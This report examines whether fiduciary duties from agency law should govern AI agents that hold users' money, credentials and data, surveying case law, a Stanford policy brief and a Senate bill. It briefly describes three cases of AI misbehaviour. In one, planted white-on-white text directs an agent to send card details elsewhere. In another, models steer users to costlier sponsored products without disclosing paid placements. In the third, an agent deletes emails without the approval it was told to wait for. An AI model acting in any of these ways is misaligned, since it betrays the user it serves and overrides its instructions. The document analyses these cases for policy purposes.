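# What duties should govern an AI agent that handles its user's money, credentials and data

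## What agency law asks of someone trusted with another person's property

An AI agent is software built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. The agent uses tools, accounts and files to pursue a goal for a user, such as booking a flight, paying an invoice or answering a landlord's email. For such work it needs access to the user's money and often to private information.

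People have long entrusted their property to others, and courts have worked out what the recipient owes in return. These rules are called agency law. Central to them is the fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own in a defined matter. People disagree about whether fiduciary duties should apply to AI agents, or to the companies that provide them, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the duties require of a person.

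### What an AI agent may hold

A payment method is a card number, bank connection or stored balance that lets the AI agent spend the user's money. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key (a string of characters that one program uses to identify itself to another) or an access token (a pass that a service issues after the user logs in). Anyone who presents a valid credential generally gets access, so holding one is almost the same as holding what it protects. Files include documents, photographs and mail, and they often contain other people's secrets as well as the user's. Many AI agents also keep a memory of past sessions, which can include the user's address, an illness they mentioned, and the most they were willing to pay last time, which would be useful to a seller.

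An AI agent can receive instructions from people other than its user. The provider, the company that develops the agent or offers it to users, writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the user usually does not see. Outsiders can also add instructions through prompt injection, in which they plant text in a page, message or file that the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. For example, a shop's web page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI agent that reads it to send the customer's card details elsewhere. This can work because a language model takes in the user's request and the shop's page as the same kind of text.

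### The agency relationship and actual authority

The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, adopted in 2005 and published in 2006 (Georgetown Law Library, *Restatement of the Law*). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, produces it. It sets out, in numbered sections, rules drawn from decided cases. Courts cite it heavily but don't have to follow it, because it is not a statute. The Institute lists Deborah DeMott of Duke University as the Reporter, who leads the drafting. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott counts seven states that have put many of the general rules into legislation, often with the same results in court. She adds that agency law may differ less between common-law countries than other subjects do.

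Section 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as "the fiduciary relationship that arises" when a principal shows someone that they are to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. This report calls that person a legal agent, to distinguish them from an AI agent. Both sides must agree. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, gives the example of a shop owner who advertises for staff and finds a stranger already serving customers. There is no agency because the owner wanted a legal agent but never agreed to this one.

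Control means that the principal can give new instructions along the way and can end the legal agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract. Acting "on behalf of" someone has a narrower meaning in law than in economics, where almost anyone who performs a service with some discretion counts as an agent. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) notes that garage mechanics and architects fit the economists' definition but need not be legal agents. A legal agent has the power to change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract that the principal must honour.

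Actual authority sets the proper limits of that power. Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time of acting, the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it done. Open Casebook illustrates this test with two examples. An assistant whose boss asks for a cup of coffee probably has no authority to charge a $12,000 espresso machine to the boss's account, because nobody could reasonably read the request that way. An assistant who buys a $5 coffee unasked, having read in a trade magazine that bosses like it, probably has no authority either, because the idea came from the magazine rather than from anything the boss said or did.

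Section 2.02 extends authority to steps the principal never mentioned if they are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the legal agent reasonably understands those objectives. A driver sent across the country with a parcel may therefore buy petrol. The hard cases concern acts that look like part of the job. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, a son had for years signed medical papers for his mother, who read little English. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission forms and an agreement to send any dispute to arbitration instead of court. The trial judge thought his authority covered all the documents. The appeal court disagreed because his mother had authorised only the papers that admission required, and the arbitration agreement was optional. A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in *Northern Health Facilities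 v. Batz*, where a blind man had asked his wife to sign for him and stayed in the room while she read and signed everything. The two cases involved similar documents but differed in what each patient had said and done.

A legal agent without actual authority can still bind the principal if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has authority. This rule, called apparent authority, protects the outsider. The principal must honor the bargain but has a claim against the legal agent.

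### The duties of loyalty

The Restatement divides a legal agent's duties into loyalty and performance. Section 8.01, the general rule of loyalty, requires the legal agent to act for the principal's benefit "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". It covers conduct that none of the narrower rules describes, such as desertion, which is DeMott's example. Either side may end the relationship by telling the other, but a legal agent who stops work without saying so leaves the principal at risk of missing deadlines. In *Maples v. Thomas*, lawyers abandoned a prisoner on death row and filed no timely appeal. The US Supreme Court refused to make the prisoner bear the consequences.

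Section 8.02 bars legal agents from taking a material benefit from a third party by using their position or in connection with the principal's business. In one example, a client hired a New York firm to find a suitable business partner, and the firm made a side agreement with the company it recommended and collected a referral fee without telling the client. A principal in that position does not have to prove any loss, and the legal agent's belief that the arrangement was harmless is no defence. The benefit need not be cash. DeMott includes a bank giving a company officer the chance to buy shares in a new offering, as thanks for past business and in hope of more. English law is also strict about this. Kingsley Napley's *Supreme Court dismisses appeal against decision giving principal a proprietary claim* (2014) reports a dispute over the €211.5 million purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel company,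 in which the UK Supreme Court held that a secret commission belongs in equity to the principal.

Under section 8.03, a legal agent must not deal with the principal as an adverse party or on behalf of one. A buyer's adviser, for example, may not also be the seller or the seller's representative. In *Zendejas v. Redman*, a father engaged a man to find a horse for his son. The man found one but withheld material facts about its history and did not disclose that he was also the owner's sales agent. The horse turned out to be untrainable. A principal who does not know that such dealing is customary in a trade does not consent to it by hiring someone from that trade. Some courts make an exception for "ministerial acts", which require no judgment or skill on the second party's behalf. Section 8.04 also forbids an agent to compete with the principal while the relationship lasts, as a broker does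 by buying for the firm's own account just ahead of a customer's large order.

Section 8.05 bars a legal agent from using the principal's property, or using or disclosing the principal's confidential information, for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. Doing so is misappropriation. In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Miller*, a Maryland court held that a licensed insurance agent breached a fiduciary duty to the insurer by helping to arrange a loan for a customer's premium and then using the money to repay another lender on an unrelated transaction. A legal agent who diverts money to someone else's use breaches the duty even without keeping any of it.

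The rule on confidences also covers subagents. A subagent is someone a legal agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, and the legal agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. In *Veleron v. Morgan Stanley*, a borrower had pledged shares as security for a loan, and the lender hired an investment bank to sell them if necessary. The borrower alleged that the bank had bet against the shares with inside knowledge that the lender was about to demand more security. The court held that the bank could owe a duty of confidentiality as the lender's subagent, even though it had not signed a confidentiality agreement with the lender. Unlike the duty not to compete, the duties about property and confidences continue after the relationship ends.

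### The duties of performance

A loyal agent can still lose the money, so Section 8.08 also requires the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and holds agents who claim special skill to the standard they claim. DeMott cites a title agent, who was supposed to check that a property was free of other people's claims but issued an insurance policy without first getting a lender to release its claim on the land. The usual test is ordinary negligence. DeMott (2017), in *Corporate Officers as Agents*, argues that company officers should be held to this standard too, but acknowledges that this is contested, since Delaware judges the care of company directors by the more forgiving standard of gross negligence.

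Section 8.09 requires a legal agent to act only within the scope of actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. Open Casebook's *Agency* includes the case of a Ms. Simpson, who exceeded the express instructions of a man named White when she bought a farm for him, then signed an agreement to resell part of the land. White wanted to keep the farm but disown the resale. The trial court thought this inequitable, and he appealed. The case shows that other people can make plans based on an agent's unauthorized act before the principal learns of it.

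In *Gantler v. Stephens*, a 2009 Delaware case about disobedience, a bank's board had decided to look for a buyer and told management to give bidders the documents they needed. The shareholders who sued alleged that two officers who opposed the sale promised one bidder the documents but never sent them, and that the board heard nothing about this until the bidder withdrew. DeMott argues that, if these allegations are true, the officers also breached a separate duty to keep the principal informed.

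That duty is in section 8.11, which *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* (O'Hare, 2019) sets out in full. A legal agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the legal agent "knows, has reason to know, or should know", if the principal would want to know them or if they are material to the legal agent's work. But the principal may choose not to hear about certain things, and the legal agent need not disclose facts if doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else, as when a lawyer holds another client's secret.

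The Delaware Court of Chancery applied section 8.11 in *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016). Yahoo's chief executive had asked a board committee to approve a large pay package for a new second-in-command while withholding the candidate's name, position and qualifications. The new hire left after fourteen months with nearly $60 million. The judge found only a credible basis for investigation and acknowledged that the explanation might be innocent. O'Hare doubts that the ruling will last, because the Delaware Supreme Court in *Gantler* had derived officers' duties from corporate law without mentioning agency. That argument concerns company officers, so it doesn't affect how section 8.11 applies to someone who is plainly a legal agent.

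The last duty matters most to anyone who holds money. As DeMott summarises section 8.12, a legal agent must not mix the principal's property with anyone else's (commingling) or deal with it so that it appears to be the legal agent's own, and must keep accounts of what comes in and goes out and give them to the principal. JD Supra's *Hot Water Alert! Agent Should Not Co-Own Account with Principal* describes a California man who was his uncle's legal agent and shared a joint account with him. He withdrew some $42,000 before his uncle died in 2018 and $250,000 shortly afterwards, and an appeal court confirmed that he had to return money he had deposited there and later taken. The duty to account also binds people who may have stolen nothing. The Arkansas Supreme Court found that an employee who ran a store, with sales of about $398,000 over seven years, had "completely failed" to keep accurate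 records and render an accounting to the owner, and it put the burden of doing so on the employee. Agreement and custom can relax the ban on mixing, as the Supreme Court of Nebraska's *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* (1986) notes in a dispute over a farm manager's books.

### Informed consent

A principal can permit conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. For example, a client may be content for a broker to take a commission from the other side if the client knows about it and the price is good. Section 8.06 sets the conditions for valid permission. The legal agent must act in good faith and deal fairly in asking for it, and must disclose every material fact likely to bear on the principal's decision. This includes facts the legal agent ought to have known, unless the principal has made clear that he or she already knows them or does not want to. A legal agent who acts for both sides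 of a transaction must tell each side about the other.

EM Law (2025), discussing recent English litigation over secret commissions, warns that revealing only part of a commission arrangement may not be enough for informed consent. In a California case that DeMott cites, a principal's consent to some leases had no effect because a legal agent had a personal interest in them and misstated their interest rates and other terms.

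The other condition is that the principal must consent to either a particular act or transaction, or acts "of a specified type" that one would expect in the normal course of the relationship. A borrower could agree that a mortgage broker will take a one per cent commission from a named bank on a particular loan. The borrower could probably also agree to such commissions from lenders generally, if they are a normal part of the broker's work. A clause letting the broker "receive benefits from third parties" would probably fail, because it identifies neither an act nor a recognisable type of act.

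The restriction rests on what consent means here. DeMott likens it to consent in personal injury law, which is actual willingness for a particular thing to happen, and to ratification, in which a principal who knows the facts approves an unauthorised act afterwards. It is difficult to be willing in that sense about a deal that nobody has yet proposed. With a blanket waiver, the principal would be approving before there were any facts to disclose, so the disclosure condition would have no effect.

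The parties can agree by contract to raise or lower the standard of care, and to exclude certain matters from fiduciary duty. Auction houses, for example, are the legal agents of sellers, but their standard terms let them consult experts over a seller's objections and cancel a sale if they decide in good faith that a catalogue description was wrong. But the parties cannot set up a relationship in which one acts for the other and under the other's control, and then use a disclaimer to cancel its fiduciary character. Courts look at what the agreement does, whatever the parties call it. How much a contract can exclude before no fiduciary duty remains is less settled, and a company drafting terms of service would have good reason to test that limit.

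### Why agency is fiduciary in every case

Agency is a fiduciary relationship in itself, while some other relationships become fiduciary only when a court finds that one person placed special trust in another. A legal agent owes duties of loyalty even when the agent holds none of the principal's property and exercises no discretion. The US Supreme Court relied on this link between agency and fiduciary duty in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), where the sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court on the state's behalf. The majority held that the sponsors were not the state's agents because they owed it no fiduciary duty and were not under its control.

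DeMott explains the rule by the risk a legal agent creates for the principal. The legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, so contracts the legal agent signs bind the principal, and facts the legal agent learns are treated as known to the principal in dealings with outsiders. A principal exposed to that much risk needs assurance that the legal agent is using the power for the right ends. Loyalty also fills gaps in instructions, since no principal can foresee every situation. A legal agent must interpret an instruction in the way that serves the principal, not in the way that suits the legal agent.

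Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* calls the Restatement's explanations limited and at times unpersuasive. It offers a simpler one, that a person who chooses to act through someone else should bear the costs and receive the benefits of that choice. On this view, the legal agent owes loyalty because the principal pays for the legal agent's mistakes, and so the legal agent may not take the principal's gains. The two explanations mostly support the same rules, and both fit a user who must pay for whatever an AI agent orders.

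The rules, however, assume a person on each side. Section 1.01 requires one person to agree to act for another, and Kleinberger (2011) concludes from this that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, "even when serving an intermediary function". An AI agent can hold a card number and sign in to a bank, but on this view it cannot owe anyone loyalty or be sued for an accounting. People disagree about who, if anyone, owes the user a legal agent's duties when software does the acting. Some would place the duties on the provider, which writes the system prompt and may profit from what the AI agent buys. Others answer that software is a tool and nobody involved is a legal agent. A third group holds that contracts and payment law already protect users well enough, and a fourth would write the duties into the AI agent's design.

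## The case for fiduciary duties on the companies that provide AI agents

In *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in detail that the provider of an AI agent should bear a legal agent's duties. They accept that the software itself cannot owe anyone loyalty. The law treats it as an instrument of the person using it, and it has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. They would therefore place a duty of loyalty on both the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which offers the AI agent to users.

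Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose a fiduciary duty on the companies that provide AI agents without a statute. Agency law requires the principal to control the legal agent, and someone who asks an AI agent to book a hotel does not have that kind of control over the company behind it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, questions whether AI agents suit the role of legal agent at all. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid that dispute by using agency law only as a template for what the duty should contain, and they ask Congress to impose the duty by statute.

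### Why disclosure would not be enough

A company may earn more when its AI agent serves someone other than the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which introduced Buy for Me in April 2025. The feature buys goods from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in the app and recording what they buy from its competitors, and it could also gain by steering them towards its advertisers. It does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

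The example establishes a motive, but it doesn't show that Amazon's AI agent has chosen badly for anyone. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026), written for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, describes a study that comes closer to showing actual conduct. Researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton tested how language models behave when advertising is involved. In most cases the models nudged users towards more expensive sponsored products, even at double the price of an identical alternative. They also recommended sponsored payday loans and failed to disclose paid placements. Owens and Law add that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. That figure is weaker evidence, because people planning a large shop may be more likely to use the assistant.

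Consumer law usually deals with a conflict of interest by making the company disclose it. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure has some value, but only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative provider to choose. Unlike a shopper who can see the other products on the shelf, the user of an AI agent may never see the options it passed over. The user may also have let the agent act without asking for approval, even to accept a website's terms and conditions. This user would receive a notice that the provider "may earn commission" weeks before the relevant purchase, and might not read it.

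Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods, does not fit the problem well either. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, a product that is safe and works exactly as intended can still increase the company's profit by harming the user's interests.

### The four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues derive at least four obligations from the duty of loyalty. One is that developers and deployers would have to disclose any material commercial relationship, such as a referral fee or revenue-sharing deal with an outside company, that could influence the AI agent's decisions. This extends the endorsement guidelines of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which already call for people who recommend products to disclose such connections.

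Providers would also have to prevent the AI agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners "in ways that materially undermine the user's interests". The brief gives the example of a travel AI agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. This duty is weaker than agency law's rule against side benefits, which applies even when the benefit causes no loss. A provider could apparently keep a disclosed commission that left the user no worse off.

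The obligation about data is closer to the traditional rule. Without the user's informed consent, a company could use what it learns through the AI agent only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and sales to third parties would all need that consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they trade shares on a client's information, even if the client is not harmed. Similarly, the operator of a shopping AI agent could not secretly study its users' purchases to learn what its competitors charge.

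Finally, the company would need the user's affirmative consent before taking certain high-stakes actions or acting in sensitive areas that a statute would define, such as financial services. The paper rejects a general rule that a person must approve every step, since that would defeat the purpose of using an AI agent.

None of this amounts to a general duty of care or obedience, and many failures of AI agents have nothing to do with conflicts of interest. In one case the brief describes, a security researcher at Meta told OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted them without waiting, and no company profited. The brief proposes addressing such cases separately, by requiring companies to tell the FTC when their agents depart from instructions in harmful ways.

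The proposed duty is limited in scope, following the model of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs private pension plans in the United States. ERISA makes someone a fiduciary only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. An employer that runs its own pension plan is a fiduciary when it invests the plan's money, but not when it decides to close a factory, even though the closure may hurt the same workers. Under a similar statute, a retailer would owe loyalty when its AI agent chooses a kettle for a user, but could still set prices in its own shop as it liked.

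The proposal would begin with sectors that the law already regulates closely, such as healthcare and finance. This is politically cautious, but the first version of the statute might not cover shopping and hotel booking, which are the proposal's main examples.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, goes further in several ways. It would let users bring an AI agent of their choice to the largest online platforms, and would require the agent to act in their interests. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from his office, presents it as a measure for competition as well as consumer protection.

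The introduced bill appears to be close to the draft. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* shows the same titles and 25-page length. A description of the introduced version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) matches the draft on users' rights, non-waiver, registration, certification and penalties. The firm's list of duties also matches, except that it omits the draft's limit on passing authority to others.

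In July 2026, S. 5051 was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, with Warner as the only listed sponsor. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, on switching between online services, had Republican and Democratic co-sponsors when he reintroduced it as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), but Congress has not passed it.

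#### Which AI agents it covers

The U.S. Senate discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would regulate any "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets these AI agents do what the user can do, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms.

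The definition describes a well-behaved AI agent, one whose authorisation is documented and limited in scope. If a user gives an AI agent a password with no limits and no record of the arrangement, the agent may fall outside the definition and therefore outside the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not address AI agents that take control of a user's browser and deal with a platform as though they were the user. Nor would the bill cover an AI agent that only sorts files on a laptop or buys from small shops.

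The definition of a provider is broad by comparison, covering any entity that operates or offers a custodial user agent, even a user who runs one only for themselves. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist running open-source software at home would have to register with the FTC before using a platform's interface.

#### The six duties in section 3(g)

Under the draft, a custodial user agent:

- (A) must reasonably safeguard the privacy and security of the user's data;
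- (B) must not act in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- (C) may collect, use and share the user's data only as reasonably necessary for the delegated service, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose;
- (D) must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position;
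- (E) must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete;
- (F) must not pass its authority to another entity, or to an AI system that another entity operates, unless the user has specifically authorised this and the recipient owes the same duties.

Clauses (B) and (D) add the duties of obedience and care that the Stanford brief lacks. Clause (F) resembles the law on subagents, which matters because AI agents increasingly hand parts of a task to one another. Clause (E) resembles the duty to account, although it is unclear whether anyone can yet make records that reliably show why an AI agent acted as it did.

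The rule on self-dealing is weaker than it looks. Clause (B) forbids a benefit only if it comes at the user's expense, and no clause requires the provider to disclose its commissions. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office confirms that providers could charge fees, carry advertising that does not depend on tracking the user, and "even potentially" use affiliate links, as long as they do not put their own interests ahead of the user's. A human adviser to a buyer could not take the same affiliate payment without disclosing it. The draft also does not prohibit the provider from mixing the user's money with its own.

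Clause (B) also has a smaller wording problem. It concerns benefits to the custodial user agent, which the draft defines as software, but a commission benefits the company that offers the software. The FTC would probably interpret the clause to cover the company's gain, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect, but the drafters could easily name the company explicitly.

#### Waiver and the provider's responsibility

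The draft is stricter on consent than agency law, which lets a principal who knows the facts permit a particular conflict of interest. Under the draft, neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" can waive, limit or modify the duties. A provider also could not lower a user's reasonable expectations by putting a contrary term in its terms of service.

Such a rule makes sense because companies get consent from millions of people who click a button without reading, and agency law would hardly recognise most of that consent as informed. But the rule prevents bargains that a well-informed user might want. Someone might gladly let a provider sell anonymised statistics about their grocery purchases in exchange for a free service, and clause (C) might forbid this if the data could still be linked to them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow such an exchange with informed consent.

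The six duties formally fall on the software, so the draft needs a further clause to make the company responsible. A provider must take "reasonable measures" to ensure that its AI agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own for enforcement and removal from the register. One bad purchase might therefore not count against a company whose safeguards were reasonable. This standard is considerably gentler than a legal agent's responsibility for a subagent. However, the deregistration clause applies to a provider whose AI agent "has violated" the duties, and it includes no pattern requirement. The FTC would have to reconcile the two provisions in its rules.

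#### Registration, certification and penalties

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their AI agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance, but the agency or an approved certification body would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. Platforms could turn away AI agents whose providers had not registered.

The certification bodies would publish standards at least as demanding as the six duties and periodically check whether AI agents met them. A certificate in good standing would create a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, meaning that the FTC would need evidence to conclude that the provider had breached its duties. This would spare the FTC a great deal of routine work, but it would also make the quality of the certifiers very important. The draft excludes any body that a single provider or platform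 owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one such company. A body that five large providers funded equally would pass this test, even though it would depend entirely on the industry it was judging.

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Counting violations this way suits the kind of harm AI agents are likely to cause. If one setting leads an AI agent to overcharge 10,000 people by $4 each, no victim has much reason to complain, but the provider faces penalties for 10,000 violations. Users could file complaints with the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue.

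### From information fiduciaries to AI fiduciaries

Scholars proposed similar duties for online companies long before AI agents could spend money. TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's website, credits the idea to Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin later developed the best-known version and called the companies "information fiduciaries". Doctors, lawyers and accountants must be loyal to the people they serve, take care in their work and keep confidences. Balkin argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe their users the same kind of duties.

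Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces the AI AGENT Act's duties to this proposal, which Balkin also developed with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. One of the proposal's rules was that a platform should share a user's information only with companies that had agreed to similar rules. Clause (F) applies much the same idea to authority.

The most influential attack was *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), written by two Columbia professors, one of whom, Lina Khan, later chaired the FTC. They doubted that these companies could be loyal to users while also serving shareholders and making money from surveillance. They also feared that the proposal would do harm even if it did some good. If lawmakers came to think of Facebook as something like a family doctor, they might become complacent about its size and power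 and abandon stronger regulation too early.

Balkin and Zittrain's idea never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that it failed because platforms don't fit fiduciary law, but that it could still work for AI. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation of power, and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and in his view platforms lack all three. A person scrolling through Facebook has not asked the company to do anything in particular. But someone who gives an AI agent a card number and asks it to rebook a cancelled flight has set a purpose, handed over a power, and must now rely on how the agent uses it.

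The argument works well for AI agents that hold money or credentials but is less certain for a general chatbot, and Marks does not claim that every AI system qualifies. Courts would look at how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. He thinks an AI system's own speech can help create the duty. If an AI agent repeatedly assures a user that it is looking only for the user's best deal, the deployer would be responsible for the trust this encouraged. The deployer would then owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system undertook to do, and could not disclaim these duties in its standard terms of service. The duty of loyalty would rule out kickbacks and self-dealing.

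Marks believes that courts can begin this work without new legislation, whereas Genasci Smith and colleagues think a statute is necessary. They differ partly because they are discussing different areas of law. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that a provider could become a legal agent at common law, because the user doesn't control it. Marks relies on the older practice of finding a fiduciary relationship on particular facts, where one party has come to depend on another. That approach doesn't require control, but providers could not easily predict the result. A company might also avoid fiduciary duties by changing its advertising. Two companies whose AI agents have the same access to a user's bank account could owe different duties because one promised "a trusted adviser" and the other "an automation tool".

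Marks's approach also depends on someone bringing a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users will rarely notice when an AI agent steers them to an affiliated company, and that each user will usually lose only a little. This seems to me the stronger consideration for ordinary purchases.

 A lawsuit is more realistic when an AI agent has mishandled someone's savings.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

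Khan and Pozen's best-known objection concerns company law. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if a new law also required Facebook to put its users first, its directors would have to breach one duty to fulfil the other. In their view, shareholders' interests would take priority unless legislation clearly ranked users higher. Piety agrees in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that the conflict is fundamental.

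In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that this misunderstands Delaware law. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, and a duty to users would be one of the company's legal obligations, like a tax or a safety rule. Directors who deliberately made the company breach that duty could be personally liable, even if the breach raised profits. Tuch also points to financial services, where companies have long owed fiduciary duties to clients while their directors owed duties to shareholders. He finds no court, policymaker or company in that industry that has treated these duties as conflicting in the way Khan and Pozen describe. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same point about healthcare and finance.

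Tuch has the stronger legal argument, particularly where a statute creates the duty. He is less convincing on the practical worry that a company with a strong financial motive will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can. He answers that self-interest is the usual reason for imposing fiduciary duties, and that they are most valuable where the temptation is greatest. That is true, but whether the duties work depends on precise rules and on someone enforcing them. Tuch himself says that advocates need to be more specific about what the duties would require.

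Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain companies that rely on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. The bill's supporters see this as an advantage, but users who now get an AI agent free might have to pay for one.

Khan and Pozen's fear of complacency applies less to the AI AGENT Act than to Balkin's proposal, because the bill does not rely on a duty of loyalty alone. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, pairs that duty with a user's freedom to change AI agents without losing access to a platform. A user who distrusted Amazon's AI agent could use a competitor's agent to shop on Amazon. Owens and Law support fiduciary duties but likewise say these duties are probably insufficient without antitrust enforcement and privacy law.

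### Whether the FTC could enforce the duties

The FTC would have to register providers, recognise certifiers, write rules, hear appeals from AI agents that platforms had turned away, and punish violations. Its recent AI cases have mostly been simpler. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do, and against two businesses that had made false promises about earning money with AI. Those cases concerned the companies' marketing claims. To show that an AI agent was disloyal, the FTC would need to know why the agent chose, for example, one hotel over another.

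Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks this may be very difficult. People choose products for many reasons, including price, status and ethics, and an AI agent often has to infer which of them matter. If it books the provider's affiliated hotel, it may have favoured the provider or made a plausible mistake about what the user wanted. Kolt (2026) worries more broadly that monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

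Owens and Law argue that if companies cannot ensure that their AI agents act in good faith for users, that is a reason not to deploy the agents rather than a reason not to regulate them. This argument is persuasive for payments that a company chooses to accept, but less so for honest errors. Human legal agents also make such errors, and the law usually requires only that they take reasonable care.

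Agency law suggests a more practical answer to Goodman's problem. It bans secret benefits, so a court does not need to work out whether a commission influenced the advice. An FTC investigator applying such a rule could look at the provider's contracts and accounts without interpreting the AI agent's reasoning. The draft loses much of this advantage because its test depends on whether the user suffered a detriment. Steering users towards the provider's own products would still be hard to prove under either rule, because it need not involve an outside payment.

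Genasci Smith and colleagues would also give investigators better evidence by having AI agents use short-lived digital credentials that identify the user, the company controlling the agent, and the limits of the agent's authority. At present an agent often presents the user's own credentials, so a bank sees only the user and cannot tell when a request exceeds what the user authorised. The draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop standards for the new credentials, but does not require providers to adopt them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make adoption a condition of registration.

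Political control of the FTC is a further difficulty. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, and she worries that the registration scheme relies on a more independent FTC than now exists. Whoever controlled the register would decide which companies' AI agents could use the largest platforms' interfaces. A president could press the FTC to favour an ally or exclude a critic. Independent certifiers would offer some protection, but the FTC would decide which certifiers to recognise.

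### The losses the bill leaves open

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The legislation does not settle whether the booking binds the user, or whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the cost if the agent misunderstood or a prompt injection misled it.

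The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The group's remit covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention users. A principal whose legal agent breaches a duty can ordinarily claim compensation or recover any secret profit the agent made. The draft gives the user neither claim, so a user who wanted their money back would still have to rely on the contract with the provider, the rules of the card network, or existing payments law.

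## The case that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense

The Stanford brief and the Senate bill both draw on the duties of a legal agent but leave open whether anyone in the arrangement is one. Cheong and colleagues argue that the software, at least, is not ready to be one. They accept that the comparison is natural, since someone who tells an AI agent to book a flight home before a daughter's recital, and to move a dentist appointment if there is a conflict, sets a goal and leaves the means open, as a client does with a broker. But they think the comparison fails for three reasons: no single pair of parties fits the roles of principal and legal agent, the software lacks the abilities that the duties presuppose, and the threat of liability has no effect on it.

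### Control spread over several parties

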